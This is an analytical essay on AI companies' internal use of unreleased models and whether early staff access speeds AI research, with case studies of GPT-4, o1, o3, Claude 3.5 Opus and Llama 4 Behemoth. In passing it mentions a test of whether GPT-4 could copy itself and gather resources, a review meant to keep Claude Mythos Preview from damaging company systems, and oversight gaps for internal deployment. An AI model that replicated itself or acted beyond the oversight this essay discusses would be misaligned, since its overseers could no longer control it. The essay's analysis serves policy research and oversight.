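# Early staff access to unreleased AI models and the head start it gives in AI research

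## What early internal access is and why it could speed up AI research

Early internal access is the use of a new AI model by the staff of the company that built it, before customers or the public can use it. It is ordinary practice at companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test and refine their newest models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. OpenAI's staff, for instance, had GPT-4 for about half a year before the public did.

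Besides looking for faults, staff can use the model in that time to write code, analyse experiments or generate training data, and much of the work at these companies is building the next model. The company whose staff have the best model might therefore do AI research the fastest. Some forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on this. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which the mid-2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* uses as its example, an AI system inside the leading company takes over AI research completely, while publicly available models are months behind.

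### The stages of a model's life

Companies train large language models in two main phases. In pretraining, the company trains a neural network to predict text, which produces a model that can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, it trains that model further until it behaves like an assistant. During training, the company saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model from particular points in the process, and staff try some of them before training ends. Some versions are helpful-only, meaning they lack a released model's safeguards and comply with requests it would refuse.

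Once a checkpoint seems good enough, the company begins broad internal use by opening it to a large part of its staff. It then announces the model and may release it in two steps, first in a restricted release to chosen partners or customers and later in a general release to any paying customer or member of the public. Some models never reach general release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in May 2026, points out that a company can keep a model to itself for the model's whole life.

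Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting security holes in software, documents most of this sequence. The training data included synthetic text from other models, so older AI systems had already contributed to this one. Because early signs in training pointed to very strong capabilities, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review before letting most of its staff use a model. The review was meant to make sure that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and its decision against general release. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. The evaluation organisation METR had already urged companies, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*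 (January 2025), to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, since a test just before public release comes too late to catch harm done inside the company.

In practice the stages overlap. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which says the company gave staff several snapshots during late training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Internal use of that model therefore had no single start date. The versions staff used in the early weeks were also unfinished, and presumably somewhat worse than the one customers eventually got.

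For this reason, "the gap" between a company and the outside world can start at the end of training, the first broad internal use, or the announcement. For GPT-4, Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* counts about seven months from the end of pretraining to release, while *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts six months of availability inside OpenAI. For Mythos Preview, six weeks separate the first staff use from the announcement, but there is no general release date to count to. Counting from the end of pretraining tends to overstate what staff gained, because a model fresh from pretraining does not yet work well as an assistant. Counting from the announcement leaves out the secret period, which matters most here. The release gap, from first broad internal use to general release, comes closest to the time in which staff could work with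 something that others lacked.

The release gap measures time, so even an accurate figure doesn't show the capability gap, meaning how much better the best internal model is than the best publicly available one. The capability gap can be large even when the release gap is short, and it can be zero when the release gap is long. For example, if a company withholds a model for a year and a competitor releases an equally good one after two months, the withheld model gives the company's staff no capability advantage for the remaining ten months.

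The mid-2026 essay *Model access for third-parties* gives a simple formula for how a lag in access translates into a productivity gap. Let *U*(*t*) be the uplift, the gain in productivity, that people get from the best internal model at time *t*. Outsiders who lag by a fixed time *d* get *U*(*t* − *d*), so insiders are ahead by the ratio *U*(*t*) / *U*(*t* − *d*). This ratio stays constant if uplift grows by the same percentage every month, but it rises if that percentage rises, even when the lag stays the same. With figures from a forecasting model by the AI Futures group, a three-month lag leaves insiders 1.4 times as productive as outsiders in June 2028 and about 20 times as productive in May 2029. The forecasting model assumes explosive growth, and according to the essay these figures probably overstate the difference, since many outsiders do work in which AI helps less than it does in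 software. Before Mythos Preview, according to the essay, successive models differed so little that a few weeks with the older one hardly hindered anybody.

### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers mostly call this practice internal deployment, but they disagree about what the term covers. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, define it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) deliberately drop the exclusivity condition. They count any model that a company uses for "privileged tasks", which are tasks that materially shape its research, development or operational infrastructure. Their list covers AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models,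 safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. They use the term "unreleased model" for a model that only the developer can use.

Mythos Preview shows how the two definitions differ. Read strictly, Stix and colleagues' definition stops covering it on 7 April 2026, when partner organisations got access, even if every researcher at Anthropic kept using it exactly as before. Under Charnock and colleagues' definition, it remains internally deployed for as long as staff give it privileged tasks, even after a general release. An unreleased model that staff used only to draft emails would count as internally deployed under Stix and colleagues' definition but not under Charnock and colleagues'.

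Charnock and colleagues are concerned with oversight, and leaving out exclusivity is sensible for that purpose, because a model's autonomy inside the company and who checks its work matter equally whether or not the public can buy it. A head start, however, requires exclusivity. A company that does its research with a public model may work faster than it did last year, but its competitors can buy the same help. The model must also be used for research, since otherwise it doesn't speed research up. Early access can therefore produce a head start only where an unreleased model does privileged work.

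The definitions also affect what outsiders can learn. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for information on how a company has used a model, including to develop other models. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies which facts about internal deployment a company must disclose or make public. In Pistillo's reading, it remains unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment, partly because the Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call the result circular because regulators cannot find out on their own which internal systems exist, and so "oversight requires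 information that only oversight could compel". Most of the evidence about early access therefore comes from companies' system cards and staff remarks, and the companies decide what to include.

### The argument in steps

The case that early access speeds up AI research runs as follows.

1. A company's staff get a new model before anyone else, and it is better than any model available outside.
2. They apply it to AI research at once. They need no procurement process, as a corporate customer would, and no regulator's approval.
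3. Their research goes faster than it would have gone with the best public model.
4. The next model is ready sooner.
5. The staff get that model first as well, and the cycle repeats with a better tool.

Stix and colleagues depict this cycle as a self-reinforcing loop in which AI systems first work alongside human researchers, and each improved system then joins the research as a better automated researcher. *Beware delaying public deployment* starts from the same loop.

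The claim about approval is fairly accurate. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their process for reviewing risks before they use a model extensively inside the company, but the developers do the reviewing themselves. The law's transparency report is due before public release. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview, which the company presented as an extra precaution, took one day.

Whether staff used a given model for research varies by case and is often unknown. Stix and colleagues note that a company can restrict a new model to a few teams or to its leadership. Even when access is wide, use may range from answering occasional questions to running whole projects. There is good evidence that companies use AI to build AI. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and Anthropic has written that existing Claude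 models assist in the development of future ones. Neither statement shows that the model used was ahead of the public one, and Anthropic's "existing" models may well be ones that customers already have.

How much staff gain from early access depends on how much better their model is than the best public one. Suppose they have a model six weeks before its general release. If it makes their research 10% faster than the best public model would, they gain about four days. If it doubles their speed, they gain six weeks. Estimating the head start therefore means multiplying the length of early access by the added speed. A release gap of several months isn't enough by itself to show a large head start, and a large capability gap over a short period may not be either.

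Theorists disagree most about whether faster research would produce the next model sooner. Writing code and analysing results are only part of the work, and a training run needs the same chips for the same time however quickly staff prepare it. Some critics, including the AI researcher François Chollet, argue that constraints and diminishing returns would prevent a runaway loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

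Early access and delayed release have different effects. If a company released every model on the day its staff got it, the staff would still have it just as early and would work about as fast. Delay mainly holds back everyone else. Public release lets other companies use the model in their own research and train their models on its outputs. *Beware delaying public deployment* counts this as plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing a model, because it shortens the time to more powerful AI and shrinks the leader's lead. A long delay could therefore leave one company further ahead while the field as a whole moves more slowly. Delay does help the company's own research in one way, because chips that would otherwise serve customers can run experiments.

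That trade-off over chips came up in ten of Field and colleagues' interviews. One participant thought $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million of researchers' salaries. Twelve participants said companies might not want to give competitors a useful tool, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) raises the same worry. In favour of release, ten participants said that companies need revenue and investors. One of the participants, a startup founder, thought people overestimate how likely labs are to keep such models secret, because holding a model back is expensive. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. The interviewers had invited 182 people and found ten of their 25 participants through acquaintances and recommendations, so I would not rely on the proportions.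 The reasons participants gave are more useful. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also emphasises commercial reasons, saying that companies release models fairly soon after training and evaluation, largely because of competition. Mythos Preview is an obvious exception.

### A head start over whom

A company can be ahead of the public, outside researchers or its rivals, but a lead over one group is weak evidence of a lead over the others.

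A company has a head start over the public whenever it uses an unreleased model that is better than the public ones. It can have this head start without being ahead of any competitor. The consequences are mainly political. People and governments form their view of AI from models that are already out of date, and a few insiders have capabilities that nobody else can examine. A restricted release does not remove the head start, since most people still have no access to the model.

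Outside researchers, such as independent safety groups, academics and professional evaluators, are in a different position because a company can give them early access without giving it to everyone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external testers, including government bodies. Charnock and colleagues note that in 2026 METR also examined the strongest in-house models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risks of internal deployment. But an evaluator who is allowed to study a model's dangers is not necessarily allowed to use it to speed up their own research, and *Model access for third-parties* is mainly about access for that second purpose.

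For claims about a race between companies, only the head start over rivals counts, and it is the hardest to establish. Rivals have their own models, so one has to compare a company's unreleased model with its competitors' unreleased models, which outsiders cannot see. The public record can mislead badly. An Anthropic employee later told a journalist, in a remark that Stix and colleagues cite, that Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the time of the release, it seemed to most people that nobody else had anything like it.

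## GPT-4, o1 and o3: the gaps at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4, o1 and o3 between March 2023 and April 2025, each after a wait of roughly four to ten months. The waits are hard to compare because each count starts from a different kind of event, and none starts from the day a large part of OpenAI's staff got the model.

| Model | Event that starts the count | Release | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
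| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Press reports of a research project called Q*, November 2023 | 12 September 2024, as a preview | Nearly 10 months |
| o3 | Public announcement, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, according to the survey *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023). Redwood Research puts the gap between the end of pretraining and release at seven months, which means pretraining ended in about August 2022. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is consistent with that estimate. The company began recruiting outside experts to look for faults in the model that August, and it had been revising the model and its release plan "since early August".

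OpenAI writes that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before releasing GPT-4. More than 50 outside experts, in fields from cybersecurity to healthcare, probed early versions for harmful behaviour, and the company retrained the model in response to their findings. The Alignment Research Center ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and found that it probably could not. OpenAI ran its in-house test attacks on the final version on 10 March, four days before the public release.

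OpenAI took this long partly because it worried that the release would push other companies to hurry, lower their safety standards and bring forward more powerful AI. Forecasters with good track records, recruited by OpenAI, predicted that a further six months' delay would reduce this effect, but the company didn't wait the extra six months. OpenAI is the only source for these motives. It also used some of the time to improve the product. According to its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, it drew on lessons from ChatGPT, which it had released in the meantime, to make the new model more factual and easier to steer.

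These months added little to the model's raw ability. On the same multiple-choice exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% after pretraining and 74.0% after further training on human feedback. The later training did make the model much easier to use. Because the outside experts had trouble working with the pretrained model, OpenAI gave them an early version that followed instructions but had few safeguards. By 16 December 2022, the company had a snapshot good enough to sit a biology olympiad exam. Staff could therefore have had a usable GPT-4 at least three months before the public did, and the six months that Stix and colleagues count is plausible.

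The launch announcement lists five internal uses: customer support, sales, content moderation, programming, and helping people evaluate the output of AI systems. Only the last two are very relevant to AI research. OpenAI claims "great impact" on the first four but gives no figures.

OpenAI also used GPT-4 in the last part of its own training, as a grader that helped teach the model when to refuse a request. The grader received a set of human-written rules, an answer from the model in training and sometimes the user's prompt. It sorted the answer into a category, such as a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style, forbidden content or a safe reply. Training rewarded the model for refusing prompts that OpenAI knew to be harmful and for answering harmless ones. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that looked almost the same, and used the grader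 to make sure that the new model did not refuse those too.

This is an early documented case of an unreleased model doing what Charnock and colleagues call a privileged task, since it supplied part of the training signal for a frontier model. This presumably saved a lot of human labelling, but the work shaped when GPT-4 refused requests and helped to finish that model. In its account, OpenAI does not connect the work to faster progress on the next model.

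Programming help could have had a wider effect, but GPT-4's programming ability was limited. OpenAI tested it on simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. It solved no problems in roughly half of them, and its best rating in a single contest was about 1300, compared with about 1000 for GPT-3.5, the model then available to the public. The standard version at launch could take in 8,192 tokens, or about 12 pages of text by OpenAI's own conversion, so nobody could give it a large body of code. If GPT-4 still made OpenAI's research 5% faster than GPT-3.5 would have (an illustrative guess), six months of early use would have gained the company about nine days.

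The gain over rivals is less clear still, because Anthropic had its own unreleased chatbot in 2022. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* dates the training of the first Claude to spring 2022, while Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* dates it to that summer. In both accounts, the company kept the model for safety work instead of releasing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since confirmed the decision, saying he feared starting an arms race, NDTV reported. Claude 1 was not released until March 2023.

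Rumours about Anthropic's chatbot seem to have changed OpenAI's plans. According to Inside Retail, OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching their chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. The rumours reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022 and spurred its chief executive, Sam Altman, to act. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month. OpenAI apparently brought it forward to avoid being beaten by a competitor, even while holding GPT-4 back partly to avoid a race.

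### o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company was releasing the preview partly to learn how people would use it and where it needed improvement (Fortune, 2024).

The ten months start from the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. Two unnamed people told Reuters that, before the dismissal, several staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that they thought could threaten humanity (*OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, 2023). After Reuters contacted OpenAI, the company acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email. According to Fortune (2023), some staff thought Q* might be a breakthrough,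 and the system could reportedly do very well on basic mathematics tests.

Later accounts connect this project to o1. Kowatek's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* describes a 2023 breakthrough that OpenAI first called Q* and later Strawberry. It combined a large language model with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and extra computing time for the model to plan and check its work before answering. Strawberry was the project name of o1, according to Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, an interview with Brown and two colleagues.

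There is fairly good evidence that o1 developed from Q*, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had o1 in November 2023. Redwood Research writes that the company kept o1 secret for ten months, but its only support, given in a footnote, is that Q* existed by that November. To turn a research system that passes basic mathematics tests into a general model, OpenAI presumably had to repeat the work on a larger scale, gather many more problems with answers that a computer could check, train the model for longer, and then make it safe and usable for customers. None of the accounts gives a date for the end of o1's training or its first use by staff, so the release gap could be anywhere from a few weeks to most of the ten months.

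The starting point is also somewhat arbitrary. Fortune (2024) noted in its report on the release that OpenAI had already published a blog post and a paper in May 2023 on improving AI systems' mathematics. Counting from then would give a gap of sixteen months, but it would be odd to call all of that a delay in releasing a model.

OpenAI gave reasons for spending more months on GPT-4 after it was trained. Ordinary development could account for most of the wait for o1, and possibly all of it, so there is no separate decision to delay its release to explain. These accounts also don't describe anyone at OpenAI using o1 in their work before September 2024. Early access would have been useful to researchers because the model was strong in mathematics and coding, but the ten months can't be treated as the length of that access.

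### o3

OpenAI announced o3, its next reasoning model, on 20 December 2024, 99 days after the o1 preview. Alongside the announcement, the nonprofit ARC Prize published o3's results on the first of its ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are sets of puzzles that are easy for most people and hard for AI systems. OpenAI's models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on this benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much computing.

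The public got a model with the name o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that it was not the one from December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences:

- The released o3 was a different model from the preview.
- It could take in images, while the preview handled only text.
- It used less computing when answering.
- OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat and for use in products.
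- OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI puzzles, whereas the preview's training had included three quarters of the benchmark's public training set.

The released model also scored lower, reaching 41% on the same 100 semi-private puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the puzzles, too few for ARC Prize to count the result.

The scores don't establish that OpenAI kept a much stronger o3 for itself, since the preview had been trained on puzzles of the same kind and used more computing power on each one. ARC Prize had not tested a version of the preview without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the difference in scores came from it. The preview may have been better at these puzzles without being better at writing code.

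The 117 days are a poor measure of staff access because the model OpenAI released in April was not the one it announced in December. The count is therefore not a release gap for the December model. For the April model, it may start too early, since OpenAI could have finished training that model at any time before the release. However, someone at OpenAI was obviously using the December model before the company announced it. At most, the dates support the conclusion that some people at OpenAI had a model of roughly this type at least 117 days before customers did. A similar problem arises with later OpenAI research models, which also became known through their results before any public release.

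Even those people may not have had the system that scored 87.5%. ARC Prize estimates that this run cost $4,560 per puzzle at the price OpenAI later charged for o3-pro, compared with about $5 to pay a person to solve one. OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower than its prices, but a researcher is unlikely to have used that setting for debugging code. The cheaper setting, which cost $26 and took a little over a minute per puzzle, is a better guide to what staff could use every day.

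ARC Prize doesn't report OpenAI's reason for the four-month gap. The list of differences suggests that much of the time went into turning a costly research system into a product. It is also unclear what staff did with o3 in the meantime. Any advantage they gained should be measured against o1, which customers already had, rather than the much weaker GPT-4o, which scored 5%. The advantage was therefore probably smaller than the jump on the benchmark suggests.

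### Early knowledge of a method

OpenAI's most valuable lead in these years may have been knowing, probably before most of its competitors, that reinforcement learning on chains of thought works, rather than early use of any model. In this method, a language model writes many step-by-step attempts at a problem, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Over many problems, the model gets better at finding a route to an answer and at noticing its own mistakes.

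Knowing such a method early is different from having a model early. A company can know that a method works before the method has produced a useful model, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in November 2023. Its staff can also have a new model for months without knowing anything that rivals don't, for instance if the model is mainly a larger version of the last one. An unreleased model gives staff an edge only until outsiders have an equally good one, whereas a company that knows a method can judge which training runs are worth its chips and use the method to improve every later model.

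Releasing a model does not reveal the method behind it. After testing the o3 preview, ARC Prize could only speculate that the system searched through possible chains of thought, with another model judging them. When the final o3 came out four months later, ARC Prize still called its explanations speculative. But competitors do learn from a release that something works, which may be the most useful part. They can then put people and chips on the problem with much less fear of wasting them.

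Competitors followed o1 quickly. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 was about as good as o1 on reasoning tasks, let anyone download it, and published a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 came out about four months after the o1 preview and fourteen months after the reports about Q*.

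The length of OpenAI's lead in knowledge depends on when the others started. If they started only after seeing o1, OpenAI had close to the full fourteen months over DeepSeek, and secrecy accounted for ten of them. Some evidence for this comes from Redwood Research, which has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the method. But this is hearsay, and other evidence suggests that rivals were already working towards it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted in June 2023 that his company was researching a related idea, as ARC Prize recalled in its post on the preview. I would treat fourteen months as an upper limit, and the lead over Google was probably a good deal shorter.

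Matching a model's performance is also easier than matching the knowledge used to build it. Redwood Research thinks that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have probably relied a good deal on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, these developers are further behind in their methods than a comparison of the finished models suggests.

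By the time DeepSeek had matched o1, OpenAI had already shown o3, so it was about one model ahead. But OpenAI's researchers could have found the method without AI's help, built o1 and then o3 on it, and stayed ahead for as long as the others needed to catch up. The sequence from o1 to o3 is therefore weak evidence that each model speeds up work on the next, even though it looks that way from outside.

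Secrets of this kind don't always give a company a lead over its rivals. Redwood Research cites the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing between a larger model and more training data. Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before DeepMind published them, so neither company gained a lead over the other. Companies can also benefit from keeping negative results secret. Redwood believes OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not be enough for massive gains. A competitor without that knowledge might need months of computing to learn this.

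Redwood Research nevertheless ranks algorithms as the least important kind of inside knowledge, and it estimates that company insiders have an overall information lead of only about 2.5 months. But it was asking what would help a well-connected outsider make AI safer. The details of a training method often matter little for that, though they would matter far more to a rival company deciding what to train next.

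## Claude 3.5 Opus and Llama 4 Behemoth: large unreleased models as teachers of smaller ones

Even if no researcher uses an unreleased model directly, its maker can use it to train a smaller, cheaper model to sell instead. OpenAI did a limited form of this when it used GPT-4 to grade refusals during GPT-4's own training. Claude 3.5 Opus and Llama 4 Behemoth are the best-known possible examples of a company going further, by keeping its biggest model off the market and passing some of its ability on to a product. Anthropic's chief executive has denied that the company did this. Meta announced that it was doing so with Behemoth, which then turned out badly.

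### How a large model teaches a smaller one

Engineers call the larger model the teacher and the smaller one the student. In ordinary pretraining, the student predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, and training adjusts it towards the token that really came next. That token is the hard target. Distillation adds a soft target, which comes from the teacher:

1. The company runs the teacher over the same passage.
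2. At each position, the teacher produces a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give 90% to "Canberra" and 6% to "Sydney".
3. The student makes its own prediction, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The company repeats this over a very large body of text.

A soft target contains more information than a hard one. From a single sentence, the student learns the right answer, that Sydney is a plausible wrong answer, and that most other words aren't plausible. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company used both kinds of target to train Llama 4 Maverick, a mid-sized model, and varied the weight of each during training.

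The teacher can also write the training material. *Scaling Laws*, a report for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), describes a common method called rejection sampling. The company gives a model many programming tasks, has it write several solutions to each, runs the solutions against tests and keeps those that pass. This takes a lot of computing because much of the text is discarded. When tests can't check an answer, another model can judge it. Meta, for example, used an earlier version of Llama 3 to pass or fail code that a computer couldn't simply run. A company can also train a reward model on such judgments and use it to score the student's answers during reinforcement learning. In all of these methods, a better judge produces better training data.

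A large model can be useful as a teacher even if it is expensive to run. The company pays to train it once and to run it only while making training data, whereas it pays to run a product every time a customer uses it. Suppose that a teacher costs $100 million to train and 17 times as much to run per word as the student, and that serving the student costs $200 million a year. (The dollar figures are invented, but 17 is roughly the ratio of the parameters Behemoth uses per token to those Maverick uses.) Serving the teacher to the same customers would cost $3.4 billion a year. If few of them would pay that much more for somewhat better answers, the company does better to spend the $100 million on improving the student.

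The company could instead spend the $100 million on training the student model for longer. Patel and Nishball's group argue that this option is getting worse, because companies have used up most of the best text, such as textbooks and documentation, and the rest is mostly of lower quality. A strong model can supply new material in areas where good text is scarce.

An unreleased teacher can also give its owner an advantage over rivals. According to Patel and colleagues, OpenAI could make better synthetic data than its competitors while it alone had GPT-4. They name training on GPT-4's output as one of the main reasons many Chinese companies and developers of open models caught up quickly after the release. The owner of a closed model can also use the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, while customers usually see little more than the finished text. But rivals can train on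 the student's output once it is on sale, so withholding the teacher only slows the spread of its abilities.

This advantage differs from the one staff get by using a new model themselves, because it goes into a product that customers and competitors can use as soon as it comes out. It speeds up a company's research only indirectly, for instance if its researchers work with the student model before release. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless count generating training data as a privileged task, so under their definition a teacher would be internally deployed even if no employee ever chatted with it.

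### Claude 3.5 Opus

In 2024, Anthropic said it was working on Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It released Sonnet that June and an improved version under the same name later in the year, but it did not release Opus.

Patel and colleagues wrote on 11 December 2024 that Anthropic had finished training Opus and that the model performed as well as its size would predict. Instead of releasing it, they wrote, Anthropic had used it to generate synthetic data and for reward modelling, which, together with user data, had significantly improved Sonnet. They argued that because the new Sonnet cost about as much to run as the old one, selling Opus as well would have made no economic sense.

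This claim is stated as fact, with no source given alongside it. The new Sonnet's performance is consistent with the claim, since it had the best score at the time on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. However, more training on better data from any other source could have produced the same improvement.

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* had already given a less flattering account, in which anonymous people inside Anthropic said that Opus was delayed because its performance was disappointing for its size and cost. SemiAnalysis dismissed such claims as fear-mongering, but cost is part of the explanation in both accounts, and both could be true. A model can outperform its smaller relative by about as much as its size would predict and still not be good enough to justify its price.

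Dario Amodei addressed the rumours on 29 January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He was mainly defending American export controls on chips to China, but he first disputed the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". This mattered to the comparison because the cost of a secret teacher model would arguably count towards the cost of training Sonnet.

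Taken literally, "in any way" excludes distillation, synthetic data, grading and reward modelling by any larger model, including one that customers already had. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* treated the sentence as ruling out synthetic data from an unreleased Opus. The programmer Simon Willison, who had seen the rumours, remembered them as claims that Sonnet was a distilled version of another model. That is narrower than the claim SemiAnalysis made, but the wording covers both.

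It is less clear which version of Sonnet Amodei meant. He says it was trained nine to twelve months earlier, between late January and late April 2024, which fits the model released in June. SemiAnalysis was writing about the later version and its additional post-training, so both statements could be true if Amodei meant only the first version. But he also says that Sonnet "remains notably ahead" of DeepSeek's model in many tests, and in January 2025 the natural model to compare was the improved version that Anthropic was then selling. He was also answering rumours, the most prominent of which concerned the improved version. He therefore more likely meant both versions, though the dates leave some doubt.

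Amodei's denial covers only how Anthropic trained Sonnet. He doesn't say whether Anthropic finished Claude 3.5 Opus, how good it was, whether staff used it in their own work, or whether it helped train any later model. He does say that DeepSeek and American companies have more chips than they need for their headline models, and sometimes use them "to train larger models that are not yet ready" or models that took more than one attempt. This could describe Opus, but he doesn't name it.

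In May 2025, an Anthropic spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that Opus was coming soon. The next Opus model the company released was Claude Opus 4, and it never released a Claude 3.5 Opus. Anthropic's CEO denied in writing that 3.5 Opus had taught Sonnet, and although he had an interest in the answer, his denial outweighs an unsourced claim from outside the company. Claude 3.5 Opus is often given as the standard example of a company privately using its best model to improve a cheaper one, but the evidence is too weak to support that use.

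### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's Llama 4 family is a documented case. On 5 April 2025 Meta released two of its models, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download, and previewed a third, Behemoth. All three use only part of their network, the active parameters, to process any given token.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Status on 5 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | Released |
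| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | Released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | Still training |

Meta called Behemoth its most powerful model yet and claimed that it beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta credited distillation from Behemoth for the quality of both released models, although in its more technical description it named only Maverick as the student.

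Meta used Behemoth as a teacher before it was finished, through a method called codistillation, in which the student learns from soft targets that the teacher produces during its own pretraining. As a rule of thumb, running a model on a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, and training it on a token takes about six. Running Behemoth over Maverick's training text for soft targets alone would therefore have taken more than five times as much computing as training Maverick on that text. But Behemoth had to process most of the text for its own training, so the same calculations could serve both models. Meta ran Behemoth separately only for the extra data it added for Maverick.

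A teacher can thus be useful before a company has anything to release, and even before it has a model that staff would want to use. The release gap doesn't include this benefit, because it starts with broad internal use. The size of the benefit is unclear, because Meta reports "substantial quality improvements" in Maverick but gives no scores for a version trained without Behemoth. Its claims about Llama 4 also deserve some caution. Williams (2026) recounts in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the benchmark results had been "fudged a little bit". Meta had tuned particular versions to do well on prominent tests and released different ones.

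Meta repeatedly delayed Behemoth's release. It had planned to release the model in April 2025, to coincide with its first conference for AI developers, and then in June. By mid-May, the internal target was autumn or later, according to Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025). Meta had not publicly committed to any of these dates. Engineers were struggling to improve the model, and staff doubted that it was enough of an advance on earlier ones to justify a release. Some worried that it would not match what Meta had already said about it.

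In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. Slashdot's summary of the report, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*, adds that teams stopped testing Behemoth after Meta announced its new Superintelligence Lab in June. In August, the lab's head, Alexandr Wang, and his team abandoned Behemoth and began a new model from scratch. Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025) reports that Meta was also considering using other companies' models in its own products, which suggests that Meta had no secret lead.

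In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) blame the failure on several decisions. One concerned attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. To save memory, Meta divided long texts into fixed blocks, and in most layers the first token of a block had no access to anything before it. This would break up any chain of reasoning longer than one block. Midway through the run, Meta also changed how the network assigned tokens to its parts and switched to text from its own web crawler, but the team had trouble cleaning that text. This is SemiAnalysis's view from outside Meta, which has not confirmed it.

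Distillation recovered part of the investment in Behemoth. According to the same analysis, Maverick and Scout avoided some of Behemoth's design faults because they learned from its output probabilities and did not have to copy its architecture. They still inherited its limits, and neither was the best model of its size. Because a teacher also passes on its weaknesses, a company gets only a modest advantage from distilling a poor large model.

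### When a delay means disappointment

Behemoth was useful inside Meta and never released to the public, but it was probably no better than the models outsiders could already buy from other companies, and may have been worse. Meta's staff therefore most likely had no capability lead, however long the company kept the model private.

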